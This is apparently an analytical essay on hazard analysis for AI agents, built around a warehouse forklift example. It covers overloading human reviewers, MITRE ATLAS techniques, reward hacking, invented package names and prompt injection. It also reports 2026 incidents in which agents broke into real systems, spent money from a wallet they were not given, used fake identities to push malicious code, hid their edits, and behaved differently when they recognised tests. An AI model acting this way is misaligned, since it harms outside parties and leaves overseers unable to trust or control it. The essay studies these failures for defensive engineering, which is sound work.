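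None of these experiments included an attacker, who can choose what to submit and try again after a refusal. Suppose a reviewer approves only 4% of dangerous requests. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of getting at least one approved. A good reviewer would become suspicious well before the twentieth attempt, but only if the same person sees every attempt and the software doesn't present each one as new.

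An attacker can also behave well for a while to make people less careful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied what reviewers were told about how often a drafter made mistakes. The true error rate was 30%. When the instructions gave it as 3%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, compared with none of 40 when the instructions gave the true rate. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that got through were in reviews where they had not done so. These figures are not error rates for human reviewers, but they show that the reviews failed for lack of checking rather than because the check was too hard. The fake Postmark tool also gained its users' trust by behaving well at first.

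### Pilots who switched off their warnings

The best experiment on deliberate attacks against operators concerns aircraft. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, put 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 in a flight simulator and attacked three of the systems pilots rely on. None of these systems uses machine learning, but the study shows what skilled people do when a safety system repeatedly gives false information.

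One attack affected the collision avoidance system, which warns of nearby aircraft and, if they come closer, orders the pilot to climb or descend. Pilots must obey within seconds. The simulated attacker tried to trigger ten alerts during a flight of about 30 minutes, when no other aircraft was nearby.

Most pilots obeyed at first, but 26 of the 30 later reduced the system's alert level, on average after four or five false orders. Of these, 15 finished the flight with warnings but no orders, and 11 with the system on standby, which gives neither. Three of the other four suspected that the alerts were false but thought it too risky to reduce the level, and the fourth did not know that the option existed. All 30 said they would have done the same in a real aircraft.

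Another attack set off the alarm that tells pilots to pull up because the ground is too close. Of the 30 pilots, 20 abandoned the landing on the first approach, and only one of those 20 did so again on the second. Twelve pilots eventually switched the alarm off, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight.

In both cases the pilots first obeyed false warnings, as good procedures require, which let the attacker cause unnecessary manoeuvres. The pilots later reacted, reasonably, by disabling or ignoring the system, and so lost a safeguard that might have given a true warning.

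The third attack shifted the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, so that the beam led to the runway's far end. Twenty-six of the 30 pilots abandoned the approach, at an average height of 930 feet, with just over a minute left before touchdown. The other four landed because they could see the runway well. Lights beside the runway also showed pilots whether they were too high, independently of the beam. Several pilots said that bad weather would make the attack harder to handle.

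Smith and colleagues' figures probably do not transfer exactly to real flights. The pilots knew that the study was about cyber attacks, which may have made them quicker to disbelieve the alerts. Each flew without a full crew, using two gaming computers and general-purpose controls. The experimenter also conducted the interviews, which could have made the answers more positive. This matters less for the main result, because the simulator recorded what the pilots did.

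For each forklift alarm that an operator can silence, the study suggests asking how many false alarms would make a reasonable person silence it, whether an outsider could cause that many, and whether anything else would stop the forklift once the alarm was off.

### How many requests a reviewer can check

An attacker can also defeat a reviewer by overloading them with work. If an AI agent sends one reviewer 600 requests in an eight-hour shift, the reviewer has an average of 48 seconds for each. If an attacker causes the agent to send 1,800 requests, the average falls to 16 seconds.

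A sensible reviewer would check some requests carefully and glance at the others, which the average does not show. Suppose a careful check takes 40 seconds and catches 95% of dangerous requests, while a glance takes 4 seconds and catches 20%.

| | 600 requests | 1,800 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for each | 48 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Requests checked carefully | 600 | 600 |
| Requests given a glance | 0 | 1,200 |
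| Chance of missing a dangerous request | 5% | 55% |

The reviewer carefully checks as many requests as before and works harder overall, but misses dangerous requests 11 times as often. The calculation assumes that dangerous requests look like the others at first. If they stand out, the reviewer can choose them for careful checks, and the flood of requests does less damage.

The attacker can overload the reviewer with a flood that lasts only an hour. The usual 600 requests a day arrive at 75 an hour. If the attacker adds 200 within a single hour, the reviewer has 13 seconds for each of 275 requests. A manager who looked only at the daily total of 800 would conclude that the reviewer had a comfortable 36 seconds for each.

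A reviewer who refuses to hurry can carefully check 90 requests an hour, so 185 are still waiting when the burst ends. The queue then shrinks by only 15 an hour and takes more than 12 hours to clear, which is longer than the shift. The engineer therefore has to find out what happens to a request that nobody answers. If the software approves it after a time limit, the attacker can get a dangerous change through without deceiving anyone. If the software rejects it, an urgent request to close an aisle may fail.

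### What ATLAS lists

It would be wrong to say that ATLAS ignores people. In release 2026.07, MITRE lists several techniques that work through a person's trust or time:

| Technique | What the attacker does | Result that MITRE describes | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Sends deceptive messages | Access to the victim's systems | Realized |
| Impersonation | Poses as a trusted person or organisation | The victim does something for the attacker | Realized |
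| LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation | Changes parts of an answer that make it look trustworthy | The user trusts the answer and the attack goes unnoticed | Demonstrated |
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Floods analysts or reviewers with work | Wasted time | Feasible |

Impersonation is broad enough to include a fake message from a manager telling a reviewer to approve a route change. The technique of manipulating trusted parts of an answer covers links, suggested next steps and details of retrieved documents. Its sub-technique for citations covers those that are wrong, invented, or correct but lead to data the attacker supplied. The last kind is probably the hardest for a reviewer to catch. The source exists and supports the claim, so the reviewer would have to check who wrote it.

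In its entry on poisoned tool definitions, MITRE also notes that a user interface may hide some of the instructions that reach the model, so a reviewer may see less than the agent does. An engineer should therefore compare what is on the reviewer's screen with everything that influenced the request.

The flooding technique is the closest match to the overloaded reviewer. MITRE describes attackers who send an agent large numbers of minor actions that need human approval, but the only result it names is wasted time. This leaves a tracing gap, because the description doesn't cover what happens when the reviewer starts to only glance at requests and approves a dangerous one.

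In release 5.1.0, MITRE also describes attackers who make a model perform badly so that people lose confidence in it, and lists the costs of fixing the system and doing its work by hand. In a warehouse, doing the work by hand might mean that tired or inexperienced staff drive forklifts, which is also a hazard.

### The human-approval mitigation

One ATLAS countermeasure, Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions, depends directly on the reviewer. The version listed in PromptRiskDB, a third-party database, in May 2026 requires a person to approve an agent's actions before the agent takes them. Other tools, such as agents that audit the first agent, may help, but a person makes the final decision.

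Human review can work well against a hijacked agent. If hidden instructions lead the agent to propose a dangerous route, a reviewer who knows the warehouse may reject it without knowing about the attack. The reviewer can also catch faults that no catalogue lists.

MITRE acknowledges that extra approvals take time, and advises matching the amount of oversight to the consequences. Minor, repetitive tasks may need very little, while serious ones may need approval from several people in different organisations. This advice reduces the load on reviewers, but it addresses only the approvals that normal operation requires. An attacker can use the flooding technique to increase the number of requests. A hazard analysis has to consider both entries together, because a reviewer who can stop a hijacked agent at 600 requests a day may not be able to at 1,800.

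Sorting requests by consequence also creates a new decision for an attacker to influence. If the agent itself decides which route changes are minor, an attacker who controls the agent can avoid careful review. Dangerous changes could also escape careful review by accident if the rule assesses each change separately, because ten minor changes could together send forklifts through a busy aisle.

Help from another AI system has its own difficulties. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging output from an AI system they knew was usually right, and concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is not straightforward. An audit agent that marks most requests as safe could make the reviewer pay more attention to the rest, or could discourage the reviewer from checking the ones marked safe.

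### Treating the reviewer as a component

Engineers often only list a human reviewer as a safeguard, but there is a good case for also analysing the reviewer as a component, as STPA allows. Its four kinds of unsafe command fit approvals well. The reviewer can approve a dangerous route, fail to approve a necessary change, approve it too late, or leave an approval in force after people have entered the aisle. The analyst then looks for possible causes of each, some of which may be in a threat catalogue, such as a flood of requests or a false message from a manager.

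An engineer can identify how a reviewer might approve a dangerous action without estimating how often it would happen. One objection is that people, unlike valves or sensors, notice odd things that nobody told them to look for, and their performance changes with the task, the hour and the attacker's behaviour. That variation would make a fixed failure rate misleading, but it doesn't count against the analysis itself.

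Another objection is that the analysis could go on forever, since an attacker can also target a second reviewer who watches the first. Adding reviewers helps less than it seems. If two overloaded reviewers each miss 55% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, about 30% will get past both. But the same flood of requests reaches both reviewers, so they will probably hurry at the same times and over the same kinds of request, and the true figure could be close to 55%. The analysis can reasonably stop at a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention, such as a mechanical limit on the forklift's speed, though an attacker may have other ways to defeat it.

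A company could also use the analysis to blame reviewers, especially if the record contains only "reviewer approved unsafe action". Including the 16 seconds available for each request in the causal scenario directs attention to whoever set the workload.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee certain systems to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. This awareness helps reviewers question persuasive explanations, but it does not give overloaded reviewers more time.

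A company can test its reviewers by planting dangerous requests that the system will not carry out and counting how many they approve. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to catch all of 60 planted requests to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. The test should include a busy hour, because a miss rate measured at 48 seconds per request may not hold at 13 seconds. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, so even this test may underestimate the miss rate.

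A simpler exercise needs no test data. The engineer assumes that the reviewer approves every request for an hour, then works out where the forklifts could go, how fast they would be moving, and who might be in the way.

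## Failures and misbehaviour with no attacker

A reviewer who approves every request for an hour lets through a dangerous route whether it came from an attacker or the agent worked it out from an old floor plan. The second case is a non-adversarial failure, meaning harmful behaviour by an AI system that no outside attacker caused.

### What an attack-only list drops

In 2019, two years before MITRE launched ATLAS, Microsoft published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which its staff wrote with Harvard researchers. It lists 11 intentional failures, such as poisoning and model theft, and six unintentional ones. The forklift examples below are not from that paper.

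| Unintentional failure | Meaning | On the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The system earns its reward in a way the designers did not want | It drops pallets at the nearest door because each drop counts as a delivery |
| Side effects | The system damages its surroundings on the way to its goal | It clips a rack on the shortest route |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training or testing | The warehouse buys vests in a new colour |
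| Natural adversarial examples | An input that nobody altered causes an error | It misses a worker carrying a white sheet |
| Common corruption | Noise, tilt or zoom degrades the input | Vibration blurs the camera's picture |
| Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in realistic conditions | All the trials took place in an empty building |

Six of the list's 17 entries, about a third, involve no attacker. That fraction depends on how the list divides failures into entries. Distributional shift and incomplete testing, for example, often describe the same event, since a better test would have revealed the shift. The list also predates ChatGPT and has no entries for false answers, harmful advice or agents that break into computers, so a list limited to attacks leaves out more today than it did in 2019.

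Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, argues that ATLAS concentrates on malicious intent and largely excludes drift, unfairness and unintended model behaviour, and that these often carry higher operational risks. Huwyler is right about the exclusion, because every ATLAS tactic requires an adversary. It has an entry for package names invented by models only because an attacker can register them.

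Huwyler's own data give little support to the claim about higher risks. The data cover 133 incidents reported to the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025.

| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six categories together | 9 | 7% |

Huwyler defines unreliable outputs as those that occur without outside manipulation, so at least a quarter of these incidents apparently had no attacker. The figures are doubtful, though, because the paper's methods section contradicts its results, giving the period as 2019 to 2025 and naming unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. The "misuse" category also combines prompt injection with employees' use of unapproved tools and with deepfakes, where the AI system did what its user wanted. The counts do not measure the losses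 from these incidents.

The database also covers only reported incidents. Huwyler suspects that bias and drift score low because companies rarely publish internal failures. For example, a person detector that got slightly worse each month would probably not make the news until a forklift hit someone. The 27% figure is therefore decent evidence that failures without an attacker are common among reported incidents, but it is a poor estimate of their share of all failures.

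Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) reach a similar verdict on ATLAS, with less care, in a vendor report, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They separate AI security, which protects a system from attack and unauthorised use, from AI safety, which concerns whether it behaves reliably and in line with human values. They give ATLAS a "No" for content safety, which is roughly fair, but also for multi-agent systems and tools, which is hard to defend because MITRE had already added Zenity's agent techniques. Only Cisco's own framework gets a "Yes" in every row of their table.

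Even that framework would not cover the forklift's problem with the new vests. It organises technical threats under 19 attacker objectives and adds 25 categories of harmful content, but the forklift case involves no attacker, and hitting a person is not a form of harmful content.

### When use differs from training

Training adjusts a model until it does well on average over its examples. The average can stay good while the model does badly on some small group. If a share s of the workers wear new vests, and the detector misses a fraction m₁ of the people in old vests and m₂ of those in new ones, then:

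Overall miss rate = (1 − s) × m₁ + s × m₂

Suppose the detector misses 1% of people in old vests and 30% of people in new ones. If new vests make up 1% of the test pictures, the measured miss rate is 1.3%, which may look acceptable. Once half the staff wear new vests, the rate rises to 15.5%. Nobody has changed the model, and the test was accurate for the conditions it represented. Separate miss rates for each kind of vest would have exposed the problem, if somebody had thought to split the results by clothing.

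Sheahan (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only when a model meets the full range of real use. She proposes having reasoning models study how users respond, to detect and diagnose these failures. A warehouse could similarly study its operators' emergency stops. The method depends on somebody reacting, so it would miss cases where a worker never noticed how close a forklift came.

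### Rewards for the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. A route-planning agent that loses points for each recorded near miss could improve its score by sending forklifts down aisles without sensors.

Current models do exploit such openings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

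A small calculation shows why hard tasks are risky. Suppose honest work solves a task with probability p. Cheating always produces something that looks like a solution, but the grader detects the cheat with probability d. A solution that passes earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. Honest work then earns p on average and cheating earns 1 − d, so cheating pays better whenever:

1 − d > p

If a success scores one point and the grader catches 90% of cheats, cheating scores 0.1 on average. Honest work scores 0.5 on a task it solves half the time, but only 0.05, half as much as cheating, on a task it solves 5% of the time. Subtracting a point for each detected cheat would lower the average for cheating to −0.8, so honest work would score higher at any difficulty. This calculation simplifies real training, where a model has to produce a cheat before training can reinforce it, and a heavy penalty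 may reinforce cheats that are harder to detect.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio making a similar argument about the OpenAI agents involved in a hack of Hugging Face in July. Bengio thinks that automated graders probably rewarded cheating they failed to notice in earlier training. His explanation comes from outside OpenAI and would be hard to confirm without the company's training records.

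### False answers and harmful advice

A language model produces likely text, and a false sentence can be as likely and as fluent as a true one. Scoring can make false answers more common. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. Nobody had tampered with the chatbot, and the passenger had no reason to doubt it. A similar error about a forklift's safe load could injure somebody.

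Advice can also be harmful without being false, because its effect depends on who reads it. In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot, Tessa, after the chatbot gave dieting tips to people seeking help with eating disorders. The same tips would be ordinary on a fitness website. A test that averaged over the general public would have hidden the danger, just as the overall miss rate hides the misses involving the new vests.

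Training on users' approval can add to the problem, since people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user in a mental health crisis may most need an answer they would rate thumbs-down. ATLAS's User Harm entry would fit the resulting harm, but an engineer would reach it only by tracing an attacker's actions.

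### Agents that exceed their instructions

A chatbot's mistake usually has no effect unless a person acts on it, but an agent can act by itself. In 2026, several agents did so against other people's computers.

| Agent | Assignment | What it did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI internal model | A research task | Got past a government website's access controls | Downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data |
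| OpenAI model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family | A test task | Paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it | Spent money without permission |
| OpenAI internal agent | Research medical spending | Broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Retrieved non-public data; OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Retrieve protected data from a simulated network | Submitted malicious code to a real software project | A maintainer refused the code; AISI found no resulting harm |

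By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. Forlini describes them as examples of misalignment, which means that a model does not follow instructions or does something its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted. In the hospital data case, the model's written reasoning included repeated questions about whether its actions were ethical, but the model carried on. In the wallet case, the model's reasoning described the money as "effectively abandoned".

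OpenAI's account also suggests how such conduct could survive training. A second model graded the hospital data task, but it did not consistently flag the break-in and marked some of the agent's responses correct. These misses correspond to the 1 − d in the calculation. Using one model to check another also fails if the checker misbehaves. In the most recent case, from 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

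The Medicare breach shows that a victim may not be told of an incident for months. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another Australian agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal early on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's security staff found the email the next afternoon. According to OpenAI, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

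Developers hold most of the evidence about their own agents, so what the public learns depends heavily on what developers look for and choose to disclose. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said in a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, including cases that do not look like traditional security incidents.

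Even a developer that searches can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts. A later scan of 481 million found no others as serious. METR's public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception.

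### The test in which an agent attacked a real project

The AISI case is the best documented because the institute published its own investigation and let Anthropic examine the same transcripts. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

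In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's *Incident Report* concedes that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

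AISI attributes these actions partly to the agent's persistence in trying to finish the task. Errors in the instructions made some runs look impossible to solve within the rules, but they cannot be the full cause, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. The agents also had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI had not thought one necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

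*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether the model had simply misunderstood. During the incident, its reasoning had described the real maintainer as a simulated character. The team added facts to a summary of the model's earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it separately about the situation.

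After about four additions, when asked, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The team then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples.

So better information alone did not fix the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning", because every clearly invalid argument they found led to the conclusion that the target was simulated, which let the task continue. For example, the model treated a configuration file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers admit that their evidence about how training affected the model is indirect.

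A wider test used 100 simulated scenarios and eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

These rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary use. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, and it might act differently if it believed they were real. The low rates for newer Claude models may instead understate misbehaviour, because those models more often recognised an alignment test and may have held back for that reason.

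A low rate can also reflect a lack of opportunity. When GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, such as difficulty getting an account, and less often to harm or the limits of the task. Its score of zero might rise if those obstacles were removed. An engineer who tests an agent should check why it stopped as well as how often.

### Whether the agent is an adversary

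Nobody asked these agents to break into anything, but one broke into the Medicare portal. Whether this was a non-adversarial failure depends on whose system is being assessed. It was for OpenAI, because no outside attacker caused its agent to misbehave, but not for the agency that runs the portal, because the agent was itself an outside attacker.

Intent is a poor criterion for deciding which cases to list in a catalogue, though it still matters to courts and to developers deciding how to retrain a model. The person who assigned the research on medical spending did not mean to do wrong. It is harder to tell whether the agent did, because the main evidence is its written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 made bad arguments for whatever let it continue. Curators who excluded every case in which an agent had described its victim as simulated would be leaving out attacks because of the attacker's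 own excuse.

Under a test based on method, what matters is what the agent did, regardless of motive. False identities, malicious code and hidden instructions are familiar attack methods, and the maintainer needed the same defences whoever was behind them. On this view a catalogue should include the cases, though ATLAS would need some adjustments. An authorised test that affected strangers is not clearly an incident or an exercise. The "realized" level requires a threat actor, so MITRE would have to decide whether an unsupervised model counts as one. A break-in at an ordinary website may also belong in ATT&CK, because the AI system was the intruder and not the target. Release 2026.07 does not show how MITRE will treat such cases, because it dates from the end of July and AISI published its report on 4 August.

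The method test also misses misbehaviour that doesn't resemble an attack. Suppose a warehouse agent has permission to change the forklifts' speed limit, and raises it from 2 to 4 m/s to meet a delivery target. The agent has stolen no password and deceived nobody, but with the same brakes, a forklift at 4 m/s needs 4 m to stop instead of 1 m.

System safety can identify the hazard, forklifts moving too fast to stop for a person, without classifying its cause. In an STPA analysis, the unsafe command is raising the speed limit while people are in the aisles. A hijacked agent, a badly rewarded agent or a mistaken employee could issue that command, and a mechanical limit on speed protects against all three. OWASP's entry on excessive agency comes closer to this approach than ATLAS does.

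The objection to dropping the label is that it can make an agent look like an ordinary faulty part. Suppose a network has 200 possible routes to the speed controller and one of them is unlocked. A single random wrong command has a 0.5% chance of using that route, but an agent that tries all 200 will find it. Engineers who treat the agent as a source of random faults would badly underestimate the risk, even if the agent has no wish to hurt anyone.

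Engineers should not assume an attacker when looking for causes, but they should treat the agent as one when testing safeguards. AISI similarly concluded that containment in its own tests should not depend on a model choosing not to test the boundaries. A catalogue should list the methods and label these cases separately, so that users who want only human attackers can filter them out.

Unlike a human attacker's habits, an agent's habits can change with one update from its developer, for better or worse. Mythos 5 delivered malicious code in 60% of the simulated samples, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. A warehouse would therefore have to retest its agent after each new version, including checking that the agent cannot reach the speed controller by any route.

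## Ordinary inputs that cause attack-like failures

A jacket from an ordinary shop could happen to have a pattern that hides its wearer from a forklift's camera. The jacket would be a natural trigger, which is an ordinary input that causes the same error as an attack even though nobody designed it to deceive.

A natural trigger differs from a general shift in conditions, such as the warehouse's change to new vests. A shift makes a model less accurate over many inputs, so it can be measured as a fall in average accuracy. For example, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a glass-like blur cut the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used vision model, by 9.4%. Blur makes pictures harder for people too. A natural trigger is a particular input that people find easy but the model gets wrong with high confidence. It barely changes average accuracy, and there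 is no low confidence score to prompt someone to check the result.

### Why accidents can resemble attacks

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, separated by decision boundaries. Training puts most of the training examples on the correct side of these boundaries but may leave them close to one. If an ordinary picture of a worker lies close to a boundary, a small change can push it across. An attacker calculates such a change, but a shadow or a roll of carpet on the worker's shoulder might produce one by chance.

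Models also learn shortcuts, which are cues that usually accompany the right answer in training but do not determine it. If every worker in the training pictures stands on grey concrete, the detector may rely partly on the concrete. An attacker could exploit this by laying a coloured sheet on the floor, and a burst sack of sawdust could accidentally have the same effect.

It is unclear how much of the overlap these two ideas explain. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), which collected natural pictures that are difficult for object detectors, lists several competing explanations for why deliberate attacks work, including reliance on texture and on easily disturbed features, but leaves the question open.

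### Photographs that defeated classifiers

The classic evidence is a set of photographs called ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). The researchers chose 200 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, so that any confusion between them would be a gross error. They downloaded new photographs for these categories from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They then removed every photograph that either of two versions of a common classifier, ResNet-50, labelled correctly or for which either version assigned the correct category a probability above 15%. Finally, they selected clear pictures by hand.

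The team started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Filtering them with the classifiers left 8,925, and limiting repeats of the same confusion reduced that to 1,452, from which the team chose 80. The full set has 7,500 unaltered photographs.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist calculated attacks | 1.68% |
| DenseNet-121 | About 2% |
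| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million pictures | 11.41% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |
| Graduate students (the team's estimate) | About 90% |

Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal pictures from the same 200 categories. ResNet-50's result is unsurprising, because the team had selected pictures that it misclassified. The results for DenseNet and DeiT are better evidence of a shared weakness, because the team used neither model to select the pictures and DeiT has a very different design.

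Many errors appeared to come from shortcuts. The classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and rubbish skips with rubbish lorries. In a video of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between cliff, lynx and squirrel from one frame to the next.

The filter passed 11% of dragonfly photographs, but not all of these were necessarily natural triggers. Users had supplied the labels, and some of the pictures were probably unclear or mislabelled. The filter also required only low confidence in the right answer, so some of the final pictures may have left the classifier undecided rather than confident in a wrong answer.

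Vision models have improved greatly since then, and those trained on huge collections of captioned pictures do much better on ImageNet-A. Researchers still use the dataset, and *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) includes it among its tests of unusual pictures. But a high score today is less reassuring than it seems, because the photographs were chosen to be ones that a 2015 design got wrong. A newer model may fail on different photographs, and finding those would require repeating the filtering with that model. It may also have trained on the ImageNet-A photographs, which have been public for years.

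### Signs on billboards and lights on lorries

Drivers have found natural triggers on real roads. In 2021, Business Insider described a Tesla that always stopped at the same place in the middle of a road because it mistook a picture of a stop sign on a billboard for a real one. Other owners reported cars that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light or the sun for a red one. In 2020, Interesting Engineering reported that a Tesla had mistaken red letters on a flag for red traffic lights (*Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights*).

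In another case, a Tesla followed a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights. The car's display showed a constant stream of traffic lights in the road ahead. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* notes that the car never seemed to brake hard for them, as it might have for a red light.

In the lorry case, the detector was arguably right, because those were traffic lights. The car wrongly treated them as signals for its own road. Similarly, the billboard did show a stop sign. A more accurate sign detector would not fix either problem. The car would need to use context, such as whether the sign stands on a post beside a junction or the light is moving at 100 km/h.

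All these reports come from owners' videos of software from 2020 and 2021, when Tesla described the software's response to traffic lights and stop signs as a test feature. The videos are good evidence that such triggers exist, but they can't be used to estimate how often the triggers cause failures, because nobody counted the billboards that the cars passed without stopping.

### An invented package that people installed

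Programmers often build on packages, bundles of shared code that they download by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Bar Lanyado demonstrated the danger in 2023 and tested it on a larger scale after moving to Lasso Security.

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado put nearly 48,000 "how to" questions to four models. The rate of invented packages ranged from 22.2% for GPT-3.5 to 64.5% for Gemini Pro. When he asked 20 of the questions 100 times each, the models repeated some of the invented names. All four models had 215 invented names in common. An attacker depends on such repetition, because a name that a model invents only once will never reach a second user.

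One of the names was huggingface-cli. Hugging Face has a tool with that name, but programmers install it through a package with a different name. In December 2023, Lanyado registered the invented name on PyPI, the main registry for Python, and uploaded an empty package. He also registered a meaningless name, blabladsa123, to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In three months, huggingface-cli had more than 30,000 downloads that he considered authentic. By February, the installation instructions for an Alibaba project included the package, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024).

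If the package had contained malware, it could have run on thousands of computers. Until Lanyado registered the name, anybody who followed the models' advice would have got an error message. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to a car's navigation system directing a tired driver to an empty field. An invented package name is only a nuisance unless an attacker has anticipated it and registered it.

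The download count does not show how many people a model misled. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 downloads by March 2024, and says it is unclear whether AI-generated code caused them. Someone who knew the tool's name could easily have guessed the wrong package name without a model's help.

Newer models still invent packages. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same set of nearly 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. In a comparable study of models from 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the worst models have improved far more than the best. Churilov's test did not let models look packages up, and allowing this might remove many of the errors.

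All five models had 104 invented package names in common. Churilov tracked 2,282 invented names, and within about six months 25 of them had real packages, at least one of which contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. *We Have a Package for You!* (2024) points out that checking whether a package exists is a poor defence, because the attacker may already have registered it.

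MITRE records the huggingface-cli case as an exercise and lists two techniques for it in release 5.1.0. Attackers use Discover LLM Hallucinations to find invented names and Publish Hallucinated Entities to claim them. Neither entry covers the harm an invented name could cause without an attacker. For example, a warehouse agent that invents an aisle number may cause only an error if no such aisle exists, but it could endanger people if the aisle exists and they are working in it.

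### Harmless text that an agent obeys

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which sentences are commands. Suppose a warehouse agent is summarising maintenance notes, and one technician has written to another, "Put the speed limit back to 4 m/s before you leave." If the agent can change the limit, it might do so at once, while people are in the aisles. MITRE's entry on prompt injection would not cover the note, because the entry describes an adversary who crafts malicious prompts, and the technician was only writing to a colleague.

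Well-documented accidents of this kind are hard to find, perhaps because they look like any other agent mistake. The closest case involves another invented package, react-codeshift, whose name combines those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced it to a batch of 47 "skills", files that tell AI agents how to do particular tasks. A language model had written the skills, apparently without human review.

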